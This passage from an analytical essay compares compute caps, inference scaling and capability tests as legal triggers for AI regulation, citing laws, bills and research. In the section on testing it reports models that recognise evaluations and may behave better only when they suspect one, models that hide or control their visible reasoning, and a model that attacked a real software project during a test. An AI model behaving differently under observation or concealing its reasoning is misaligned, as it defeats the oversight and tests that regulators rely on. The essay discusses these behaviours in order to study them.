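Gan applies the same reasoning to an agreement between two countries that pause development. Their chips keep accumulating, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated after two years. The other country would have less time to react, so both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. With these figures, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the figures to illustrate the argument, so the direction of the change matters more than the dates.

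In a tool-only regime, a limit on research compute slows the improvement of AI without restricting how many people use existing tools. But it slows the development of both better tools and better agents, and it reduces the danger only while it lasts.

### When AI does the research

Past rates of improvement date from when people did the research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this in the code for OpenAI's Codex. Contributors merged changes representing a very high amount of effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8% a year later.

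Ho describes the model that researchers usually use to study what could happen when AI contributes to AI research. In this model, the outcome depends on how much efficiency improves when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, better AI produces enough additional research to improve itself faster and faster. If it less than doubles, the process slows down. Some published estimates are above this threshold and others are below it.

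Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold the process back, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give: if the largest gains appear only in large runs, a million AI researchers cannot get them by thinking alone. A training cap would make the shortage worse, which is an argument for the cap. But Ho gives about a 15% chance that automated research could improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in less than seven months, and a regulator that lowered the cap only once a year would act too late.

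Barnett notes that automated research would also undermine restrictions on human researchers. A company could run thousands of AI researchers on a modest cluster, and his catalogue suggests that many of their experiments would need little more compute than that. The cap on research compute would work better, since Larsen and Dean count both the compute that AI researchers use and the compute for their experiments.

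Another proposal, a "deployment lag", would let a company use only models above a certain age, perhaps six months, to develop new ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research compute but think having both would be best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would have a larger effect in the long run.

### Whether the erosion can be reversed

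Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard each would be to undo. He thinks recovering from losing track of chips would be difficult but possible, since a determined government could search for them. He rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

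Nobody can predict when that would happen, so Barnett wants governments to act early. Every year of delay permanently lowers the cap they would need and the size of cluster they would have to find. Waiting may let researchers learn more about which systems are dangerous, but it does not restore the margin lost to better methods.

Aguirre also accepts that a compute cap may not stay useful for long. This is less of a problem for his plan than for MIRI's, because he relies on liability and risk tiers to handle AGI below the cap. But his plan has no equivalent of MIRI's Article VIII. If methods improve tenfold a year, an agency would have to lower his cap from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP within three years to keep it equally strict, and it would then have to find clusters as small as those that MIRI worries about today.

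## How extra computation at run time weakens a training cap

A training cap limits only the compute used to train a model. After training, a developer can often get better results from the same weights by using more compute on each task, a technique called inference scaling. A developer barred by the cap from training a stronger model can therefore make up some of the difference at run time.

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before answering, which helps it break a problem into parts and correct its mistakes. Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A team of agents can combine the two methods by trying different approaches and passing on whatever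 works, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

In 2024, OpenAI published early measurements of how its reasoning model o1 improved with more compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that about a hundred times more inference raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. These estimates are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis.

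### The exchange rate

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much inference it takes to replace training. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, their rule of thumb was that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using somewhat more than ten times as much compute for inference. The rate varied by technique. In programs that play games by searching through possible moves, 40 times as much search could replace a 40-fold increase in training. When a model makes repeated attempts and the results are expensive to check, replacing a tenfold increase in training took 28 times as much inference.

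*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) again measured the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute, this time with data that include reasoning models. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens of output, while the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute, although these token counts give a factor of about 14. The factor in FLOP may be lower still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

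Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, offers a formula for such conversions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

Suppose a model trained at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual inference:

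10^24 × 10,000^0.7 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is slightly more than the training compute of Grok 4. Ord rounds it up to 10^27, which is also Aguirre's cap. If the extra inference stopped helping after a hundredfold increase, the result would be only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about the level of GPT-4.

Ruiloba Portilla's factor of 25 implies almost the same exponent as Ord's formula. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord therefore agree on the rate at which run-time computation can replace training computation, but disagree about how far a developer can take this substitution.

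### Where the gains stop

Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use on four tests covering science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. For models from every period, the gains shrank as token use rose, and past a certain point scores levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also scored higher at the same level of inference. On most of the tests, newer models can use more tokens before their scores peak.

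This is evidence against a 10,000-fold stretch, but the averages mostly compare different models, so the scores at the highest token counts may partly reflect models that write a lot without being very good. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, the technique that could be stretched furthest in the 2023 estimates. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that if checking an answer takes little compute, a million times more inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. That is an inefficient trade, but it would bring a model trained with 10^24 FLOP up to the level of one trained with 10^27.

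A computer can check a formal proof, or a program that comes with good tests, with little computation. For an essay or a business plan, a person or another model has to judge the attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies this second case in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra attempts helped more than extra training if the judge was good and the task was easy enough, and the advantage shrank as the task got harder.

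Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference may therefore be least able to replace training on the hardest problems, where a developer under a cap would most want to use it.

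Some tasks are out of reach however long a model runs. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of inference could achieve before. Reinforcement learning does this largely by teaching models to make good use of long outputs, so MIRI's limit on post-training would also restrict how much existing models could gain from inference.

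The tasks that benefit most from extra computation at run time include some of the most worrying ones for a tool-only regime. A program that breaks into a computer either works or fails, so an attacker can try thousands of versions against a copy of the target. Some results in AI research are also easy to check, such as whether new code runs faster, though new training methods still need experiments.

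### Ord's warning to regulators

Compute thresholds let regulators pick out a few potentially dangerous models and leave the rest alone. Ord argued in early 2025 that inference scaling could "derail" this approach, because the owner of a model below the threshold could use extra inference to make it outperform models above the threshold. By October he had softened this view. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a fuller version of his analysis, concludes that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models above the threshold also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

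This is more reassuring for a reporting threshold than for a cap. A regulator deciding which models deserve attention can still start with the largest. But a cap is meant to keep every model below a dangerous level of capability, and it can fail even if the ranking of models by training compute stays the same.

Ord also considered counting inference toward the threshold, but saw a serious problem with it. A training threshold applies to the model itself, however it is used. If inference counted, the same model would be below the threshold in one use and above it in another, so the regulator would have to track every use. He suggests instead a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to use heavy inference. He accepts that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

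### Does heavy inference need large clusters?

Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference would need clusters that inspectors already monitor. Whether this is true depends on the size of the model and the number of tasks.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have 10^10 active weights, so it would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Suppose it normally takes a million tokens to do a long piece of work as an agent, and its owner spends 10,000 times as much:

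10^6 tokens × 10,000 × 2 × 10^10 FLOP = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could do this in about 35 hours at a tenth of full speed, or about 250 times a year. The owner would have to divide the work among many attempts or agents running at the same time, because a single chain of reasoning at 100 tokens a second would take about three years to reach 10 billion tokens.

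With 10^12 active weights, the same job would take the 16 chips about 145 days. Barnett's suggestion therefore holds up fairly well for the largest existing models and for anyone who wants to offer heavy inference to many customers, but not for somebody with a small model and a few important problems, if the model can use that much inference.

Ord adds that companies can spread inference over many sites, so as they use more of it, governments find it harder to track frontier models by watching only the largest data centres.

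### Does the cost keep it from spreading?

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord calculates that if a company needs a hundred times more inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments some time to study them.

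The economics of the trade-off show how a cap raises this cost. Epoch AI's analysis of how to allocate compute assumes, for simplicity, that ten times more training always replaces ten times more inference. A company then minimises its total compute by spending equally on both. Suppose it would choose 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^26 for inference over the model's lifetime. Under a cap of 10^24, it would need a hundred times more inference to give its customers the same results:

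Without the cap: 10^26 + 10^26 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

With the cap: 10^24 + 10^28 ≈ 10^28 FLOP

The cap would make the service take about fifty times as much compute, or several hundred times as much at Ord's less favourable exchange rate. A cap can thus keep an ability out of mass use even if a few rich users can still buy it. This would help Aguirre's aim of preventing the wholesale replacement of workers more than MIRI's aim of preventing superintelligence, because a project to build superintelligence could afford the extra compute.

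The protection fades as inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

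A strict cap would slow this decline in cost, because part of it comes from training better small models on the outputs of stronger ones. Epoch AI also warns that such models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on tests. Cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running existing models would still reduce the cost.

### Does counting all the compute behind an output help?

If Aguirre's cap applied to all the compute behind an output, as his essay suggests, it would formally cover inference scaling.

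Counting inference toward the cap would make almost no difference in practice, because the total counts FLOP regardless of how much they improve the answer. In the example with 16 H100s, the heavy inference adds only 0.02% to the total, 2 × 10^20 FLOP on top of the 10^24 used in training. By Ord's formula, the same inference could make the model perform like one trained with about 600 times as much compute. A model trained with half of Aguirre's limit could use another 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one output before breaking the cap. That would be enough to generate almost 20,000 times the output of the whole Navier–Stokes run, if its agents had 10^11 active weights. The 16 H100s would also stay under the rate cap.

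A law could give inference more weight, for example by applying Ord's formula to each use. It would then need an official figure for a model's normal inference and the right exponent for each kind of task. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives further reasons to doubt that such a measure would work for advanced agents. Several parties can share the inference for one task. The start and end of a single run are also unclear, because one agent can save a partial result that another uses later, perhaps without any information about where it came from. If an agent continues to learn as it works, its inference and training are hard to separate.

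### Training a model on its own costly answers

Extra inference can also produce training data. A developer runs a model with a large amount of inference compute, keeps the best answers, and trains a model to produce similar answers with less compute. The improved model can then generate better answers with the same extra inference, and the developer can repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

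Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero. Its network started with no knowledge of Go, and the program chose moves using a search that ran the network thousands of times. After every 25,000 games, its developers trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. Within 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network was rated 3,055 without any search, so training had enabled it to do quickly much of what had previously required a long search.

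Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody has shown publicly that the full loop works for language models. Ord takes this as a reason for doubt and lists several ways the loop could stall. Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect evidence that companies could be doing it. Companies increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes those models cheaper to run. The cost of running one broad set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Generating good training examples is therefore becoming much cheaper.

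Inference can still take a lot of compute after a single round. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to imitate long reasoning with models trained on ordinary answers. The reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights was about as accurate as a reasoning model with 3 billion and took a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models were more competitive on open-ended tasks.

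### Whether the proposals count this training

Suppose a developer uses a model with 10^11 active weights to generate 100 attempts at each of many problems and keeps the best. The developer ends up with 4 billion tokens of good answers, about as many as it took to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability.

Generating all the attempts: (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^22 FLOP

Training on the best ones: 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

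MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow 41 rounds if it covers only the training, but only one if it also covers the discarded attempts. Even the stricter count would not limit the number of rounds if a developer could treat each round as a separate run, which the draft leaves open. MIRI's restrictions on research and its list of approved methods might stop the loop anyway.

Aguirre's definition covers all of this, but his cap is so high that counting it may not matter. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could go through about 6,000 such rounds before reaching the cap of 10^27, compared with the roughly 1,160 that AlphaGo Zero went through.

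The other plans are less specific. Koopmanschap and Barten note that *A Narrow Path* regulates post-training but list no FLOP figure for it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes compute as the number of operations used in training, which could leave out the operations used to generate data.

| Rule | Heavy use of a finished model | Training on its costly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's training cap | not counted | fully counted, but far below the cap |
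| Aguirre's cap applied to all compute behind an output | counted, with almost no effect | fully counted, but far below the cap |
| Aguirre's rate cap | restricted only above 10^20 FLOP/s | not restricted as training |
| MIRI's post-training limit | not counted | training counted; depends on the rule for generated data |
| *A Narrow Path* | restricted only above 10^19 FLOP/s | regulated, no figure listed |

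A cap on making models has one advantage over the EU's threshold, because it applies whether or not a company releases them. Ord points out that a company could improve a model this way in private under the EU's rules, since oversight starts only when the company puts the model on the European market.

### Existing models on growing hardware

Most of these plans would let people keep using at least some of the models they already have. The capabilities of those models would then depend partly on the hardware available to run them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

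If every existing model stayed the same, its owners could use growth like this to run 4.6 times as many agents or to give each agent 4.6 times as much inference. By Ord's formula, the additional inference per agent would be worth about as much as 2.9 times more training compute:

4.6^0.7 ≈ 2.9

This is close to the lower estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. After three years at the same pace, capacity would be almost a hundred times larger, equivalent to a gain of about 25-fold in training. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the benefits of extra inference flatten out and companies would use much of the new capacity to serve more customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

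The growth in computing hardware would mainly make heavy inference affordable for ordinary work. It would do less to improve the best result anyone could get on a single problem, since a rich user can already concentrate a great deal of hardware on it. MIRI's agreement would track new chips but not limit the number that monitored sites could install, so a halt in training would not keep the overall effect of AI at its present level.

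Limits in FLOP/s also weaken when agent capacity grows faster than computing capacity. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year and computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, each unit of computing capacity supports about 1.8 times as many agents as it did a year earlier. A rate cap would have to fall by almost half each year to hold the number of agents steady.

Governments that wanted to supervise inference directly would have some tools to start with. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. These could work if the company cooperates and users have only modest skill. None was adequate against a capable government running its own systems, so rival countries could not yet rely on them to check each other.

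## Compute limits or capability tests as the legal trigger

Better methods and heavy inference both let a model do more than its training compute would suggest. A legislature could therefore ban any system that matches people across a broad range of work, rather than any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. A developer can check its plans against a compute limit before it starts training, but applying a capability ban requires someone to examine the system and decide whether it meets the definition.

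Lawmakers face the same choice in traffic law. A speed limit is a fixed number, which is easy to obey and enforce but too strict for an empty road and too lax for an icy one. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed suits every road, but a driver may learn only in court what speed was reasonable.

A rule that mistakenly covers a harmless model does more harm if it is a ban. The compute thresholds in current law only trigger duties such as testing or reporting, so the mistake causes the developer some unnecessary work, whereas a ban would keep everyone from getting the model.

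### How laws and bills draw the line

The EU's AI Act uses both a compute threshold and the regulator's judgement. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test scores and the number of users. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

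California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must report serious incidents and publish safety information when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

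Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the same figure of 10^26 for their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would make developers take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could release its model even if the model did badly in every test, unless Congress acted on the programme's findings.

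The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, sets duties in several tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, any company that trains a model past the compute line owes transparency and incident reports from that day. Companies with more revenue or AI spending have further duties, and the largest (roughly five) must also retain a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained a frontier model without incurring any duties. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute line by regulation, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

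The planned SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would create an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement gives no compute figure.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further by banning artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it entirely by capability.

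| Law or bill | What brings a model under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | more than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 53 (in force) | more than 10^26 FLOP | published safety information, incident reports |
| S. 2938 (bill) | more than 10^26 FLOP | federal testing as a condition of release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | a compute line, then company size | transparency, incident reports, outside assessment |
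| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "frontier" models, no figure announced | safety duties, emergency power to stop a model |
| Sanders–Casar (bill) | capabilities | prohibition |

A training cap like Aguirre's or MIRI's would go further than any of these, because it would ban a model based on the compute used to train it.

### The case against compute lines

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early and influential case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She asks whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. She concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so the kind of thresholds then in use were likely to fail.

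Her essay came out before the first reasoning models, and much of what has happened since supports her argument. Small models have overtaken much larger ones, and developers have made large gains through post-training and inference. Nobody has found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous, and the thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are round numbers.

A paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Their abilities come partly from this combination and from the compute used to run them, so a rule based on one model's traits can soon be out of date. The paper proposes regulating the companies at the frontier instead. That could work for safety duties, which can apply to a company as a whole, but a ban has to specify what the company may not build.

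Recent models show that a compute threshold can miss the models it is meant to cover. If Anthropic's statement about its training compute is right, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and S. 2938. The company would still have duties for any larger model, but the law would not class most of its new models as frontier models. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of them.

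A lower threshold also catches more models that nobody needs to worry about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many will be well behind the frontier by then. Reviewing that many models is manageable, but banning them all would be hard to defend.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 dealt with this problem by covering both models trained with 10^26 FLOP and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the second clause would have reached models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026. At ten times a year, it would have reached 10^24. The threshold would have fallen automatically, but developers would have had to judge which models were similarly capable. Mowshowitz's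 *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reports that a later version dropped the clause and required both 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill, questioning whether a law should depend on cost and compute rather than on an assessment of a system's actual risks.

Another federal bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if it was also broadly capable or designed for sensitive fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. The second condition would have exempted a large weather-forecasting model, for example. But because a model had to meet both conditions, the bill would not have covered dangerous models below the compute threshold.

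Training compute also doesn't measure what a developer does to make a model safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in both. These differences matter less if the weights are public, because users can often remove the safeguards.

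### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) accept most of this in the main defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and give much the same reasons as Erben and colleagues. They would use compute to decide who must notify a regulator and evaluate a model, and then use the results of the evaluation to help decide what safeguards the model needs.

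Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explains that if a law relied on tests alone, without such a filter, someone would have to test every new model to find the few that mattered. A regulator could also filter models by the number of users or the harm already done, but would learn these only after release.

The article assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was a fair assumption in 2024. It is weaker now, but a filter doesn't need it to hold exactly. The filter can be set well below the point where anyone expects danger, because a false alarm leads only to a test, whereas under a ban it would block a safe model.

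Heim and Koessler do not want compute thresholds to determine safeguards by themselves, and Transformer's article calls it foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model. The best arguments for compute thresholds therefore support using them as filters. Someone who wants a cap must also argue that capability tests are not reliable enough to base the decision on. MIRI makes this argument, and Aguirre's backstop relies on a milder version of it.

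### What a capability ban would have to settle

The ban that Sanders and Casar propose covers any system that equals or outperforms people across a "broad range" of work, or that someone could easily adapt to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. These criteria describe the danger far better than a FLOP limit does. A superintelligence made with 10^23 FLOP would be as illegal as one made with 10^28, and the law would not need updating whenever someone found a better training method.

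The definition is much less certain. As with Aguirre's three properties, there is no single human level to measure against, and "broad" could mean ten fields or a thousand. Some AI systems of 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still do many ordinary kinds of work badly. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether such a system already meets the definition.

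Under the bill, people can face up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A criminal law normally has to make clear beforehand what it forbids. A developer planning a training run can know whether it will exceed 10^27 FLOP, but not whether the resulting model will match people in enough fields.

Casar has also highlighted a ban on what the bill calls precursors. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Precursors are useful as a legal trigger because testers can look for them before a system is superhuman. But any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal ban on systems able to deceive people could cover most language models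 now in use. The final rules would need to specify a degree of ability, which means choosing a test and a score.

The sponsors' bill would also apply before a system is finished. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its rules. After that, companies would submit plans before development and get approval before release. Officials would need some way to decide which projects had to submit a plan before they could know what the resulting system would be able to do. A compute threshold is one obvious way to do this.

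The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This implies that a capability ban may take effect only once the forbidden system exists, and an AI able to overthrow a government might act before inspectors arrive.

### What tests could establish in 2026

A capability test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

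Small efforts can change the result of a capability test a great deal. Shen and colleagues roughly doubled Qwen 3-32B's score on a programming test with cheap additional training, and OpenAI's o1 did far better in mathematics with a hundred times more inference. A regulator that tested either model in its ordinary form would have underestimated it. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and they can never be sure they have done enough of it. They have to stop at some point, while users with other ideas can keep trying for years.

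A ban would also lead companies whose models might be illegal to want low test scores, whereas most published scores come from companies that wanted high ones. A company could get a low score without obvious cheating, by using a simple scaffold or a small token budget. Ordinary safety training can also lower scores, since a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test of how much it knows about them. A regulator would therefore need its own access to the model, preferably including a version without the refusals. Developers can also misreport compute, but an inspector can check the total against chip records and electricity bills, whereas no similar records would reveal a model's unused abilities.

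Models now often notice that they are being tested. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, reported on a security test in which a model had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. They might have been better behaved in general, or only when they suspected a test. A test cannot show which explanation is right if the model can distinguish the test from real use.

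Testers used to get some help from reading a model's written reasoning, but that is also becoming less reliable. In December the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

Even an honest model would need a great deal of testing if the danger were rare. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a model does something forbidden in fewer than one task in 1,000. With n tasks and no violations, the requirement is:

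0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999 ≈ 3,000

METR's main set has little more than a hundred tasks, and long tasks are expensive to write. A model that passed 3,000 tasks could still commit a violation once in 10,000, or about a hundred times in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

Capability tests can themselves do damage. The attack that the institute investigated happened during an evaluation with internet access. A law that relied on such tests would require secure facilities for running them.

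Someone then has to interpret the results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its safety framework. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, point out that the Financial Times soon afterwards reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such judgments. Bilge and Miotti campaign for a ban on superintelligence, but the case shows a real weakness in leaving this judgment to the developer. The legal outcome also depends on the burden of proof. A model whose developer cannot rule out a critical capability would be illegal if the law required the developer to rule it out, but legal if the law banned only models shown to have it.

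An independent agency or licensed assessor would have less reason to favour the developer, though it would still face pressure, because by the time it decides, the developer has spent its money and may have customers waiting. A legislature that sets a compute limit also has to resist lobbying, but it does so before any particular model depends on its decision.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

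By late 2026, some people inside the industry wanted limits on capability. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at an October conference of AI executives, officials and researchers suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. He adds that no institution can yet enforce such a limit, and that the US government opposes it.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not give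 a figure for this threshold, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

It does name a unit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed a week earlier that companies compare models by perplexity, which comes directly from the loss on a body of text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity should track the underlying progress.

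As a legal trigger, perplexity falls between compute and a capability test. It is a number that a developer can forecast before training and measure during the run. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't become looser when a new pretraining method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute.

But perplexity leaves out post-training, which is a serious omission for a law meant to keep tools and forbid agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit that barely allowed GPT-4 might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2 as well, along with nearly all of OpenAI's progress on reasoning and agents. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a useful measure, and says that Anthropic has stated a preference for capability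 evaluations without naming a concrete alternative.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other company's system divides it into 800, the figures are 2.5 and about 12.2. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens. They would also need to choose a common set of texts and keep it secret, or companies could train on it.

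### A design in which compute triggers review and tests decide

A law could use compute to choose which models to examine and tests to decide which ones to forbid. To illustrate the benefit, suppose developers make 1,000 new models a year, ten of them dangerous. Fifty models, including nine of the dangerous ones, are above a compute threshold. Suppose also that a good test identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones.

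| Rule | Models tested | Harmless models banned | Dangerous models stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everything above the line | 0 | 41 | 9 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | about 50 | 9 |
| Test models above the line, ban those that fail | 50 | about 2 | about 8 |

The combined rule stops nearly as many dangerous models as either alternative, and hardly any harmless ones. But it relies on both the line and the tests. If better methods moved half of the dangerous models below the line, it would stop only four or five of them, while testing every model would still stop nine. If models learned to recognise tests and only half of the dangerous ones failed them, the combined rule would again stop four or five, while a ban on everything above the line would still stop nine.

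A regulator can correct an outdated compute threshold by lowering it, or by keeping the power to cover individual models below it, as the European Commission can. The official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise the threshold. That makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that have fallen behind the frontier, but not if the aim is to find every model with a certain dangerous ability. Transformer's article notes the disagreement over which way the threshold should move but doesn't resolve it. Lowering the threshold also means testing more models. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and each would need a thorough test.

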